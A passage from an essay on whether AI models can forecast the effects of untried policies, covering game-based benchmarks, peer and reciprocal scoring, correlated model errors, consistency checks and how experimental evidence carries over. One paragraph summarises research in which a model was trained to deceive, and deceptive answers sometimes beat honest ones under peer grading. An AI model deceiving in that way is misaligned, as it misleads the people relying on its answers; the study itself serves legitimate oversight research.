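(0.43 − 0.48 × 0.68) / √((1 − 0.48²) × (1 − 0.68²)) ≈ 0.16,

which is too small to distinguish from zero with 30 models. (The 0.68 comes from a smaller set of 23 models, so this is only approximate.)

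Li and colleagues report much higher correlations with real forecasting leaderboards, from 0.79 to 0.95, and argue that their benchmark can stand in for real-world forecasting. But each correlation is based on four to six models. In their own comparison on the same models, a general capability index predicted the real scores better than their benchmark did on three of four leaderboards. The leaderboards also score forecasts of events and levels, not of policy effects.

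A game is also much simpler than a society. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that Freeciv has fixed rules and opponents that follow programmed strategies. People adapt to a policy, sometimes before it starts, and may find ways around it that nobody anticipated. A good score in Freeciv is therefore weak evidence that a model can forecast what a new tax would do.

If a model can't work out what 500 gold does in a game, that is some evidence that it would also do badly with a national budget. The evidence is limited because the model may know far more about taxes than about the modified version of Freeciv in these tests. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a manual on the game and tools for calculation, its effect score rose from −0.60 to +0.13. Much of its failure therefore came from lacking that help.

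Freeciv also differs from the real world in ways other than being easier. National budgets don't collapse nine times out of ten, as Freeciv treasuries do, so a model with sensible intervals for real budgets would look badly overconfident about Freeciv treasuries. The finding that half of the outcomes fell below the 10th percentile therefore doesn't show how often a model's real budget forecasts would miss.

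At least one failure found in a game recurs elsewhere, which makes it more worrying. Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics in which cases grow rapidly until a public-health intervention slows transmission. They gave models the first 60 days as unlabelled numbers and asked for forecasts up to 210 days ahead. Stronger models again did worse, with a correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. When growth followed a straight line before a similar crash, stronger models did better (+0.61), so crashes alone don't explain the problem.

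The same pattern appeared in real data on measles, COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation, though most of the models used little or no reasoning. Telling the models the country and start date of the COVID-19 case series reversed the pattern, but identifying the hyperinflation data made no difference. The weakness that Merrill and colleagues first found in a game therefore also occurs with real data, but how much it matters depends on the subject and on what the model knows about it.

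The models made these epidemic forecasts without being told that a public-health intervention was coming, so the forecasts don't test whether a model can predict what an intervention does. Researchers could test that with the same simulator by describing the intervention to the models and running each epidemic again without the intervention.

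## Can forecasts be graded when no outcome will ever arrive?

A simulator supplies the missing outcome, but only for an invented society. When a real council votes down a charge, only the forecasts themselves can be graded. Researchers have tried paying forecasters to predict one another's answers and checking whether a forecaster's own answers contradict each other.

### Paying forecasters to predict one another

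Karger and colleagues, who reworded the mask-mandate question so that forecasters could ignore the politics, call their method reciprocal scoring. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and splits them into two groups that can't talk to each other. Each forecaster earns more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. A forecaster who expects the other group to research the question and answer honestly should do the same, because that is the best way to predict the other group's median.

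Honest effort is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by being the only one to do something else. But laziness can be an equilibrium too. Karger and colleagues imagine that Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. A forecaster would say 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, and 500 million after serious modelling. If Anna and Bob say 0, Charlie loses the prize by saying 500 million, even if the modelling is good.

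To rule out lazy answers, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always does the serious modelling, that Bob and Charlie know at least one person will, and that the prize is worth the effort. They also assume that everyone expects serious work to lead to the same answer. Under these assumptions, 500 million is the only winning answer, but it doesn't have to be right. If the standard data on pandemics are misleading and the best forecast is 50 million, the three still win by saying 500 million. The assumptions ensure that the forecasters' answers reflect serious work, but that work leads to the truth only if their research isn't biased in the same direction.

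Reciprocal scoring can also penalize someone for knowing more than the other forecasters. Suppose an economist has seen an unpublished pilot suggesting that the congestion charge would remove 20,000 cars, but expects the other group's median to be 12,000. If she is right about the median, a squared-error penalty, in thousands of cars, is 8² = 64 for reporting 20 and zero for reporting 12. Karger and colleagues propose using large teams that share what they find. If each of the other team's 50 members has an independent 10% chance of finding the pilot, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%. Large teams work for documents anyone might find, but less well for an unusual insight that most people would reject.

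The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, gives a well-informed minority a better chance. It asks people for their own answer and for the share of others they expect to give each answer, then rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose 40 of 100 economists say the charge would cut traffic by more than 10%, but the average prediction was that only 25 would. Each "yes" scores about ln(40/25) = 0.47 and each "no" about ln(60/75) = −0.22. Another part of the score rewards accurate predictions of others' answers. People can expect to score best by answering honestly, because they reasonably treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think and so expect it to be more common than others predict. But the 40 economists would get the same score for their answers if they had all relied on the same mistaken article.

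### Two studies of reciprocal scoring

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups and asked them ten questions about 30 June, such as the temperature in New York, the price of oil and the number of new Covid-19 cases in India. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third could win prizes only by lottery. In the table, zero is the lottery group's average error, one unit is the standard deviation of that group's errors, and lower is better. (The medians are all below zero because a few terrible forecasts pull the average up.)

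| Group | People | Median error, central forecast | Median error, five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On central forecasts, rewarding people for matching the panel worked as well as rewarding them for accuracy, and both worked better than a lottery. The matching group did slightly worse on the five percentiles (p = 0.03), but that result is harder to interpret because the measure isn't a proper scoring rule. It adds up the squared distances between the result and each percentile, so forecasters get their best expected score by giving the same number five times. The matching group gave wider ranges on several questions, and the measure penalises width even when it is justified. The study is therefore weak evidence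 on whether reciprocal scoring produces calibrated intervals.

Karger and colleagues had already used the method on real policies in August 2020. Two teams of a dozen forecasters with excellent records predicted how many Americans would die of Covid-19 that year. They also predicted how many would die if the government immediately imposed each of eleven policies and each of two bundles of policies. The table gives the median forecast of lives saved in 2020.

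| Policy | Lives saved |
|---|---|
| Stay-at-home order, mask mandate and free masks together | 48,000 |
| Three-week stay-at-home order | 27,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 10 | 22,250 |
| Federal mask mandate | 20,750 |
| School closures, vaccine prize and contact tracing together | 20,000 |
| Free masks for everyone | 16,500 |
| Closing schools | 15,000 |
| $100 billion for testing | 13,500 |
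| Closing indoor dining | 10,250 |
| Closing universities | 10,000 |
| Federal contact tracing | 8,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 | 7,500 |
| $20 billion vaccine prize | 0 |

The teams never communicated, yet their rankings had a correlation of 0.83. The forecasts also fit together sensibly. The separate estimates for the three policies in the top bundle add up to 64,750 lives saved, but the forecasters estimated only 48,000 for the bundle, presumably because masks prevent fewer infections when people stay at home.

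Karger and colleagues compared the ranking with research from 2020 and 2021. In line with the forecasts, a study of 114 European regions found that limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, and that strict mask rules probably did more than closing schools and universities. Other studies found little evidence for contact tracing, which the forecasters had also put near the bottom. But several found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked highest of any single policy. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order in their question was stricter than most American ones. That may be right, but the comparison is a weak test if disagreements can be explained by differences in definition. The studies compared places that had chosen their own policies, so they don't show how many lives each policy would have saved.

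The forecasts of actual deaths could be graded, and they were too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but nearly 379,000 people died. For 2021, the median forecaster gave a 95% chance of fewer than 300,000 deaths, but the count had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. The correlation of 0.83 therefore shows that the teams reasoned alike but isn't evidence that either was right.

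In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. The most common reason was that their own team's median, even if inaccurate, seemed a good guide to the other team's.

### AI models that share mistakes

Reciprocal scoring would be inexpensive with AI models, but the models learn from much the same text and may make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports that the errors of its three models had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions, while the correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. The 0.77 figure probably overstates the problem, because the paper defines error as the stated probability minus the outcome. Two forecasters who both say 70% therefore have identical errors whatever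 happens, even if 70% was the right probability.

Shared mistakes also appear in tests with clear right answers, which avoid this difficulty. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do this more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Different models can therefore share mistakes, as can repeated answers from one model, as in Yanjie He's tests, and statistical methods with a common assumption, as in the reanalyses of LaLonde's data.

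Shared mistakes matter for calibration if a ministry judges its uncertainty by how much the models disagree. Suppose it asks many models for a policy's effect, takes the average, and draws an 80% interval of 1.28 standard deviations of the models' forecasts on either side. Each model's error has a part that all the models share and a part of its own. If the errors have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the forecasts differ from one another with a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ). The average of many models removes the individual parts but still has an error with a standard deviation of σ√ρ. With normal errors, the intervals would then contain the true effect this often:

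| Correlation between models' errors | True effects inside the 80% intervals |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 80% |
| 0.7 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 33% |

The ministry can't tell which row applies because it has no results to measure the errors against. Experiments could supply an estimate of the correlation, but it might be higher for policies nobody has tried, since the models would have less evidence to correct an assumption they share.

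Grading models against one another could also penalize the most useful ones. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026), the best team of five forecasts on 113 questions used four models. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own, but dropping it lowered the team's score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Dropping either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because they made similar forecasts and could replace each other. The exact numbers are uncertain because there are no margins of error, but reciprocal scoring would have penalized Grok 4 for the differences that made it valuable, while rewarding GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro for their similarity.

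Aitchison and colleagues use an identity that explains why differences help:

squared error of the average forecast = average squared error − average squared distance from the average forecast.

Suppose two models give an event probabilities of 60% and 80%, and it happens. Their average squared error is 0.10 and the variance of their forecasts is 0.01, so the squared error of their average forecast is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09. If training on peer scores moves both models to 70%, the average forecast still has a squared error of 0.09. It is no more accurate, and the decision-maker can no longer see the disagreement, which might have been a warning.

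A more sophisticated kind of peer grading doesn't simply reward agreement. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score a model's answer by how much it helps another model, which they call the expert, to predict a third model's answer:

score = ln P(third model's answer, given this answer) − ln P(third model's answer).

If the expert gives the third model's answer a probability of 30% at first and 60% when given the answer under test, the score is ln(0.6/0.3), or about 0.69. Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to deceive, then retrained it with these scores. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters and no access to the right answers.

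The tests used exam-style questions rather than forecasts, and peer scoring worked unevenly. The correlation between average peer scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. In one set of tests with four models, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half the models were deceptive, though a smaller expert did better. Policy questions depend on contested evidence, so the mathematics results are probably a poor guide to them.

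### Checking for contradictions

A single forecaster's answers can also contradict one another, and this can be checked without an outcome. Suppose an AI adviser is asked how likely it is that the congestion charge would remove at least 10,000 cars a day, and it answers 70%. In a separate conversation, it is asked how likely it is that the charge would *not* do so, and it answers 50%. The two results are opposites, so their probabilities should add up to 100%, but the adviser's answers add up to 120%.

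Suppose the adviser has to trade at those prices. A trader sells the adviser a contract for 70 cents that pays $1 if the charge would remove at least 10,000 cars, and another for 50 cents that pays $1 if it wouldn't. Exactly one contract pays out, so the trader collects $1.20, owes $1 and keeps 20 cents. The profit is the same whatever the charge would have done, so nobody needs to know the outcome to calculate it.

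Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use this kind of guaranteed profit to measure inconsistency. In their version the price moves as the trader trades, which makes the profit smaller. If the adviser gives probability a to an event and b to its opposite, the largest guaranteed profit is

−2 × ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

If a model gives 70% to an event and 50% to its opposite, the profit is about 0.043. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure, which is roughly the profit from answers of 50% and 60%. Their ten checks included whether a model gives the same probability to a reworded question, and whether it gives an event a higher probability than something the event implies. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the check on opposites for 58% of the questions from forecasting websites.

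Models with fewer contradictions also tended to forecast better. Across the ten checks combined, the correlation between the profit measure and the Brier score was 0.62 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.49 on questions generated from news articles. General ability explains part of this, since error rates on a standard knowledge test had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. The correlation varied a lot between individual checks, and on the news questions, models that did worse on the check on opposites forecast slightly better.

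The best single check tests whether the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, equals the probability of both. It had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71. But it concerns conditional forecasts, which can be consistent and still mislead a minister about a policy's effect. The earlier forecasts of 306,000 deaths with a mask mandate and 160,000 without one are consistent with an overall forecast of 233,000, yet their difference is not the mandate's effect.

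A check that isn't among the ten could catch this mistake. The checker asks the adviser for the effect of imposing a mandate in a severe epidemic, in a mild one, and overall. If the adviser forecasts 10% fewer deaths in each kind of epidemic but more deaths overall, it has confused a conditional forecast with an interventional one.

An AI adviser can pass every consistency check and still be wrong in every forecast. For example, an adviser that always forecasts no effect never contradicts itself, however large the real effects would be. One that always answers 50% also passes several of Paleka and colleagues' checks.

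### Training models to be consistent

Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve a forecaster by removing its contradictions. Their program asked GPT-4o mini several related questions and replaced its answers with the nearest consistent ones, meaning the prices that give the trader the largest guaranteed profit. For the answers of 70% and 50%, the repaired forecast is about 60%. The repairs reduced contradictions on the checks they targeted, but didn't reliably reduce them on other checks or improve accuracy. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on consistency scores could learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting better.

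Training a model for accuracy seems to make its forecasts more consistent too. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 52,000 questions from news articles, with rewards based on what had happened. The model's consistency on long-range questions, some about events as late as 2028, then improved by 44% on the profit measure and by 19% on a statistical one. The two experiments used different models and methods, but together they suggest that consistency is partly a by-product of forecasting well, and that training for consistency directly may not improve accuracy.

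Research on direct training continues. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) finds that consistency still varies considerably between recent models, and proposes using the trader's profit across a whole set of related questions as a training signal. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes a penalty that grows with the size of the contradiction. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) aims only to make related forecasts consistent without making them less accurate. That would still help a minister comparing several versions of a policy, since contradictory forecasts can change which version looks best.

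### Screening out bad forecasters

Defenders of peer scoring and consistency checks can reply that these methods only need to screen out bad forecasters, and that both have passed tests on questions with answers. Karger and colleagues' participants did better with peer scoring than with no reward for accuracy, and the more consistent models had better Brier scores. Passing many different checks is also much harder than passing one, and Paleka and colleagues expect that it would require a consistent picture of the world.

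This is a mostly convincing defence of screening. The adviser's answers of 70% and 50% add up to 120% when they should total 100%, so at least one of them is wrong by 10 points or more. The same reasoning works for quantities. Suppose the adviser forecasts 14,000 fewer cars when asked for the effect directly, but elsewhere forecasts 98,000 cars without the charge and 90,000 with it, which implies a reduction of only 8,000. The two estimates differ by 6,000, so at least one must be off by 3,000 or more. A contradiction therefore sets a minimum on the adviser's error, but neither consistent answers nor agreement with other models limits how large the error could be.

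The tests on questions with answers are less reassuring because they didn't measure how well people or models predict the effect of a policy. Karger and colleagues' ten questions asked about quantities with a published history, such as temperatures and share prices, and Paleka and colleagues' questions asked whether events would happen. A more relevant test would collect forecasts for experiments that are still running, score them by peer grading and consistency, and later check whether the best-scoring forecasters came closest to the results.

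## Does accuracy on experiments carry over to policies nobody has tried?

Suppose a charity holds a lottery among unemployed people in one city. The winners get a voucher that pays part of their wages if a firm hires them. An AI adviser forecasts the effect on employment, and the result falls inside its 80% interval. The government then asks the adviser about giving vouchers to every unemployed person in the country, but drops the idea. The adviser's record on such experiments is evidence about the national scheme only under the resemblance assumption, which is that results would fall inside its intervals equally often for both. But the national scheme would have differed from the experiment in several ways:

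- It would have reached people and places unlike those in the experiment.
- Job centres would have run it instead of a charity.
- Voucher holders would have competed with one another for jobs, and wages might have changed.
- Firms would have expected the vouchers to last and planned their hiring around them.
- Its effects would have built up over many years.
- The government had reasons for dropping it, and they may also be reasons why it would have worked badly.

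### The same programme in a new place

Moving a programme to a new setting is probably the mildest of these changes, yet it causes large errors. In *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, Vivalt (2020) collected evaluations of 20 kinds of development programme and found that the effects of the same kind of programme varied a lot between studies. Vivalt later used these studies as a benchmark for AI forecasts, predicting each study's result from the others. Across 47 pairs of programme and outcome, the median error was 0.093 standard deviations and the mean 0.170.

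Errors of that size are often larger than the effects themselves. Hear This Idea's *Eva Vivalt on Evidence-Based Policy and Forecasting Social Science* (2021), the notes to a podcast interview, quotes two more figures from the 2020 paper. For the median pair, a prediction about another study had the right sign only 61% of the time, and the typical error was about 2.5 times the average effect. Some programmes have more dependable effects, such as bed nets, which reduce malaria, and payments conditional on attendance, which raise school enrolment.

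An adviser's interval has to allow for this variation as well as for sampling error. Suppose earlier studies of a tutoring scheme put its average effect at 0.10 SD with a standard error of 0.02 SD, and the true effect varies between places with a standard deviation, τ, of 0.12 SD. The 80% interval for the average effect is 0.10 ± 0.03. For the effect in a new place, it is

0.10 ± 1.28 × √(0.02² + 0.12²) ≈ 0.10 ± 0.16.

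More studies would shrink the 0.02 but not the 0.12. Information about the new place can help, but in Vivalt's data the single most useful study characteristic typically reduced τ² by only about 10%, which would narrow this interval by about 5%.

AI models may forecast results in new places better than a simple average does, but the earlier comparison with GPT-6 Astra included too few papers to be conclusive.

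### Nudges in journals and in government

A nudge is a light-touch attempt to change behaviour without bans or payments, such as a reminder or a simpler letter. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared nudges published in academic journals with trials run by two large American "nudge units", which test nudges for federal and local government. The nudges in journals increased take-up of whatever they promoted by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in the units' trials.

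DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of this gap to selective publication and most of the rest to the units using different kinds of nudge, so most of it isn't a loss from scaling up. The journals' studies were especially prone to selective publication because they were small. Their median nudge had 484 people in its treatment group, compared with about 10,000 in the units' trials. With 484 people, a study can reliably detect only effects of about 6 points or more.

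The most useful evidence on the resemblance assumption is a survey in DellaVigna and Linos's (2020) working paper, which asked researchers and practitioners to predict both averages. The median forecast was 6 points for the journals, somewhat below the actual 8.7, and 4 points for the units, almost three times the actual 1.4. These forecasts would have seemed, if anything, too cautious to anyone who checked them only against published studies. Nudge practitioners did much better on the units' trials, with a median forecast of 1.95 points.

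### When a government takes over

A programme can also stop working when a different organisation runs it. Several earlier trials had found that hiring extra teachers on fixed-term contracts improved learning. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) randomly divided 192 state primary schools into three equal groups: one got a contract teacher managed by the charity World Vision, another got one managed by the Ministry of Education, and the third got none. The charity's teachers raised test scores by about 0.18 standard deviations, while the ministry's teachers, on identical contracts, had no detectable effect.

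The explanation seems to be partly political. The government was about to hire 18,000 contract teachers across the country, and the national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for them. Bold and colleagues tentatively suggest that this made the ministry's teachers doubt that keeping their jobs depended on how well they taught. The ministry's teachers also waited longer for their pay, and their schools got fewer monitoring visits.

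A forecast based on the earlier trials would have been about right for the charity and badly wrong for the ministry, although the policy was the same on paper. The problem extends beyond Kenya. Vivalt found that government programmes had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after controlling for sample size. But programmes can still work when governments run them, and Bold and colleagues cite large deworming campaigns as an example. An adviser should at least ask who will run a programme before forecasting its effect.

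### Effects on everyone else

Small experiments barely affect prices and wages, so they can't show what happens when a policy changes them. Hear This Idea gives the example of class sizes. An experiment in Tennessee randomly assigned almost 12,000 young children to classes of different sizes, and those in small classes scored higher on tests. California then spent a billion dollars on smaller classes and suddenly needed about 25,000 more teachers. Schools hired many weaker teachers, experienced ones moved to new jobs in affluent areas, and the results were much less impressive.

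Experiments can measure some of these wider effects if they randomise whole areas. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, studied one-time payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya. The study covered 653 villages, and chance decided whether two-thirds or one-third of the villages in an area got the programme. The researchers could therefore see how people fared when more money arrived around them.

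Eighteen months after the payments began, households that had received nothing were spending 13% more, about the same gain as recipients. A study that only compared recipients with their neighbours could have found almost no effect and missed most of the benefit. Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar raised local economic activity by about $2.50. An earlier simulation, built to predict the effects of cash transfers in rural Kenya, gave a range of $1.60 to $1.90, which was too low.

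This experiment still differs from a national policy. Donors outside the area paid for the transfers, so nobody's taxes rose. The transfers also totaled less than 0.1% of Kenya's GDP, too little to affect interest rates or the currency. Local prices rose by only 0.1% on average, perhaps because shops and mills had spare capacity. If a government gave everyone cash when firms were already producing all they could, much more of the money might go into higher prices.

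### When people respond to the rule itself

People base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so a pattern in past data may not hold after a policy changes. Economists call this the Lucas critique. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas used the example of a tax credit for firms that buy equipment to show how large the resulting errors could be.

Suppose a machine costs $100 and loses 15% of its value in a year, and a firm's cost of capital is 14% (both rates are Lucas's). Owning the machine for a year costs the purchase price plus 14%, minus what the machine is worth at the end. A 10% credit cuts the purchase price to $90. If the credit is still available next year, it also cuts the value of the used machine by 10%, because buyers could get the credit on a new one.

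| What firms expect | Cost of owning the machine for a year |
|---|---|
| No credit, now or later | 100 × 1.14 − 85 = $29.00 |
| A permanent credit | 90 × 1.14 − 76.50 = $26.10 |
| A credit this year only | 90 × 1.14 − 85 = $17.60 |

The permanent credit saves the firm $2.90 and the one-year credit saves $11.40, but the standard forecasting method treated every credit as permanent. Lucas's more realistic case is a credit that appears for a year at a time, about five years apart. Firms then also buy less equipment in the years without it, because its return would lower the value of anything they had just bought. When the credit arrives, the amount of equipment they want rises by about 4.5 times as much as the standard method predicts.

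Temporary experiments can mislead forecasters about the effects of permanent policies. A one-year trial of a hiring voucher could overstate the effect of a permanent voucher, because firms would bring forward hiring they had planned for later. A three-year trial of a guaranteed income might understate how many people would stop working if the payments were permanent, since few would give up a career for three years of income.

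Lucas argued that success in short-term forecasting is no evidence that a model can evaluate policies. But he thought good forecasts were possible for stable, well-understood rules, because firms' expectations are then easier to work out. Small changes may be another exception. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites an argument by the economists Leeper and Zha that people may take a long time to notice a modest change in policy, so past patterns can hold for a while.

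*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, 2026) tested the critique in simulated economies, where the right answer is available under any policy. Xu trained a simple regression and four kinds of neural network to predict the next quarter under one policy rule, then changed the rule. In three economies, conditions under the new rule stayed within the range in the training data, and the models' errors were between 0.16 and 0.28 relative to each variable's normal variation. In another economy, a new rule for government spending pushed conditions outside that range, and the errors were between 0.7 and 2.9.

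Training the models on a wider set of simulated policies cut the larger errors by a factor of about 9 to 33. The wider set covered the kind of rule that Xu then tested, which makes the improvement less impressive. The networks were also small and weren't language models. Still, the results suggest that forecasting is harder when a rule creates economic conditions missing from the training data than when only the rule itself is new.

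### Long horizons and dropped proposals

Accuracy over one time horizon doesn't guarantee accuracy over another, as the Brexit forecasts showed. Long experiments are possible, such as the Tennessee study, which lasted nearly 20 years. But by the end of an experiment that long, any ministry would have replaced the AI model whose forecasts it recorded at the start.

Selection is harder to study because nobody sees results for the proposals that governments and researchers never try. Suppose an adviser forecasts that each of ten schemes would raise employment by 5 points. Officials know things about the schemes that the adviser doesn't, and they test only the five they think best. Each of those five raises employment by 7 points, while each of the others would have raised it by 3. Because the forecasts for the tested schemes were 2 points too low, an analyst adds 2 points to all ten forecasts.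 This corrects the forecasts for the tested schemes, but those for the untested schemes go from 2 points too high to 4.

Governments may also drop proposals for being too radical. In that case the forecasts might not be biased, but the adviser's usual intervals would probably be too narrow.

### Reweighting a calibration record

Some differences between scored and unscored policies are easy to correct for. Suppose an adviser has forecast the results of 100 experiments, and a ministry wants to know how often the adviser's 80% intervals would contain the true effects of a list of untried proposals.

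| | Share of experiments | Coverage in experiments | Share of untried proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information campaigns | 80% | 85% | 25% |
| Financial incentives | 20% | 60% | 75% |

Coverage across all the experiments is 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 60% = 80%, which looks perfect. With the mix of untried proposals, it would be

0.25 × 85% + 0.75 × 60% ≈ 66%.

An analyst can get the same answer by weighting each experiment by its type's share of the untried proposals divided by that type's share of the experiments. Each incentive experiment gets a weight of 0.75 / 0.20 = 3.75, and each campaign experiment gets 0.25 / 0.80 ≈ 0.31. The estimate depends mostly on the 20 incentive experiments, so its 95% margin of error is about 16 points even if the results are independent.

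Reweighting also assumes that within each type, the untried proposals are no harder to forecast than the tested ones. If the untried incentives are ten times as large, or a ministry rather than a charity would run them, 66% is probably too high. The analyst can split the types further by size and administrator, but only if the records include those details and each group contains some experiments. LaLonde's data had a similar problem, because adjusting for age and earnings couldn't remove differences that nobody had recorded.

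Now suppose that half of the untried proposals are national taxes, 20% are campaigns and 30% are incentives. No experiment has tested a national tax, so the weight for taxes would be 0.5 / 0, which is undefined, as it was for a lottery that never picks an option. The campaigns and incentives contribute 0.2 × 85% + 0.3 × 60% = 35 points to overall coverage. Coverage for the taxes could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, which would add between 0 and 50 points, so overall coverage lies between 35% and 85%.

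Only an assumption can narrow those bounds. If the ministry assumes that coverage is no better for taxes than for incentives and at most 20 points worse, then coverage for taxes lies between 40% and 60%, and overall coverage between 55% and 65%. This range is much more useful, but someone who doubts the 20-point limit has no reason to accept it, and more campaign experiments wouldn't settle the disagreement.

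### How much trust carries over

A forecaster deserves some credit even outside the tested types, because a person who has predicted the effects of tutoring, cash transfers and medical reminders probably understands something general about how people behave. Vivalt hopes that forecasting many kinds of study will gradually show where forecasts work well. The experiments in that test were new to the models and covered a wide range of subjects, so the models have already shown some ability to apply knowledge from one setting to another.

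How well calibration on tested programmes carries over to a new type depends on how consistent it is across types. Suppose an adviser's 80% intervals contain the true effect 78% of the time on average across 12 types of programme, and this coverage has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points between types. If a new type comes from the same population as those 12, its coverage should be between about 64% and 92%. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the range would be about 44% to 100%. These ranges assume that the coverage for each tested type is known exactly and that coverage is roughly normally distributed across types. Thousands of extra questions about the same 12 types would barely change either range.

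Accuracy may vary widely from case to case. In Yanjie He's test of 40 well-known policy evaluations, differences between the cases explained about two-thirds of the variation in whether answers were right, after allowing for the model, the prompt and how intuitive the finding was.

The more serious objection is that a national tax differs in kind from the programmes tested in experiments. Experiments mostly measure how people respond while the rest of the economy stays the same. An adviser could predict those responses very well for a hundred kinds of programme and still know little about how unions, landlords or financial markets would react to a new law. The questions governments most need advice on, such as how to respond to a new kind of crisis, are often unlike anything an experiment has tested.

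Accuracy on experiments partly carries over, because a forecast for an untried policy usually includes some effects similar to those that experiments have measured. Suppose an AI adviser predicts that a hiring voucher raises its holder's chance of having a job by 6 points. Its record on experiments is decent evidence for that number. But if half of the extra jobs would otherwise have gone to other jobseekers, the national effect is only 3 points per voucher, and if all of them would have, it is zero. The adviser has no record of predicting that share unless some of the experiments measured it, so the 6-point forecast deserves more trust than any estimate of the national effect.

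### Measuring the decline

Researchers could measure how quickly accuracy falls by sorting experiments according to their distance from earlier evidence. A simple scale might have four steps:

1. Earlier studies have tested the same programme in similar places.
2. Earlier studies have tested it, but only in different places or under a different administrator.
3. Earlier studies have tested its parts, but never together.
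4. No earlier study has tested anything similar.

Someone who hasn't seen the forecasts or the results would assign the steps, using only evidence that was public before the model's training data ended. Researchers would then remove sampling error, because studies of new ideas may be smaller and noise can hide overconfidence. Next, they would compare coverage and error at each step. If coverage were 80% at the first step and 60% at the fourth, a ministry would have a reason to widen the adviser's intervals for unusual proposals, and a rough idea of how much.

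Vivalt doesn't sort the papers by distance, but somebody could, using the plans, questions and forecasts in the replication package. Xu's comparison of familiar and unfamiliar conditions is similar, but covers only simulated economies. Xu also suggests a stricter test, in which a model is trained on a range of policy rules and tested on one left out of the range. The nudge survey compares only two groups of studies, but it shows that the same people can do quite well on one and badly on the other.

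A convincing test would need more papers than the 36 in Vivalt's sample. Suppose true coverage is 80% for familiar programmes and 65% for unfamiliar ones, and the correlation between questions from the same paper is 0.3. A test would then need about 40 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if each paper supplied many questions.

The papers should also include experiments that randomise whole areas or have a government run the programme, as the two in Kenya did. Without such experiments, even the fourth step would contain mostly small programmes run by researchers, and the test would measure how accuracy falls as ideas become newer but not as programmes become larger.

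## What should an AI adviser tell someone who is choosing a policy?

A minister who asks about a national wage subsidy this month can't wait for researchers to measure how quickly an AI model's accuracy falls as policies become less familiar. The AI adviser's forecasting record on experiments covers only part of the minister's question, but the adviser can explain which part.

### Single numbers and the assumptions behind them

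The economist Charles Manski has argued for decades that policy analysts usually express too much certainty. *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (Manski 2011) criticises exact predictions that rest on assumptions few people would find credible if they saw them. In March 2010 the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) told Congress that the Affordable Care Act and a companion bill would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Its 25-page letter gave no range for that figure. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former CBO director, made different assumptions and forecast that deficits would rise by $562 billion, a difference of $700 billion. He also gave a single number. CBO did give a range for the following decade, but Manski points out that the first ten years were uncertain too.

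Two studies of American cocaine policy in the 1990s reached conflicting conclusions. The RAND Corporation estimated that cutting consumption by 1% would cost $783 million through drug control in the producing countries, but only $34 million through treatment. The Institute for Defense Analyses put the cost of disrupting supply in those countries at a few tens of millions of dollars. Officials and politicians quoted whichever study suited them, but a committee that Manski chaired concluded that neither was a sound basis for policy. Someone who asks two AI models about a policy, or asks one model twice in different words, can also get conflicting estimates and choose the one that suits them, even though neither may be sound.

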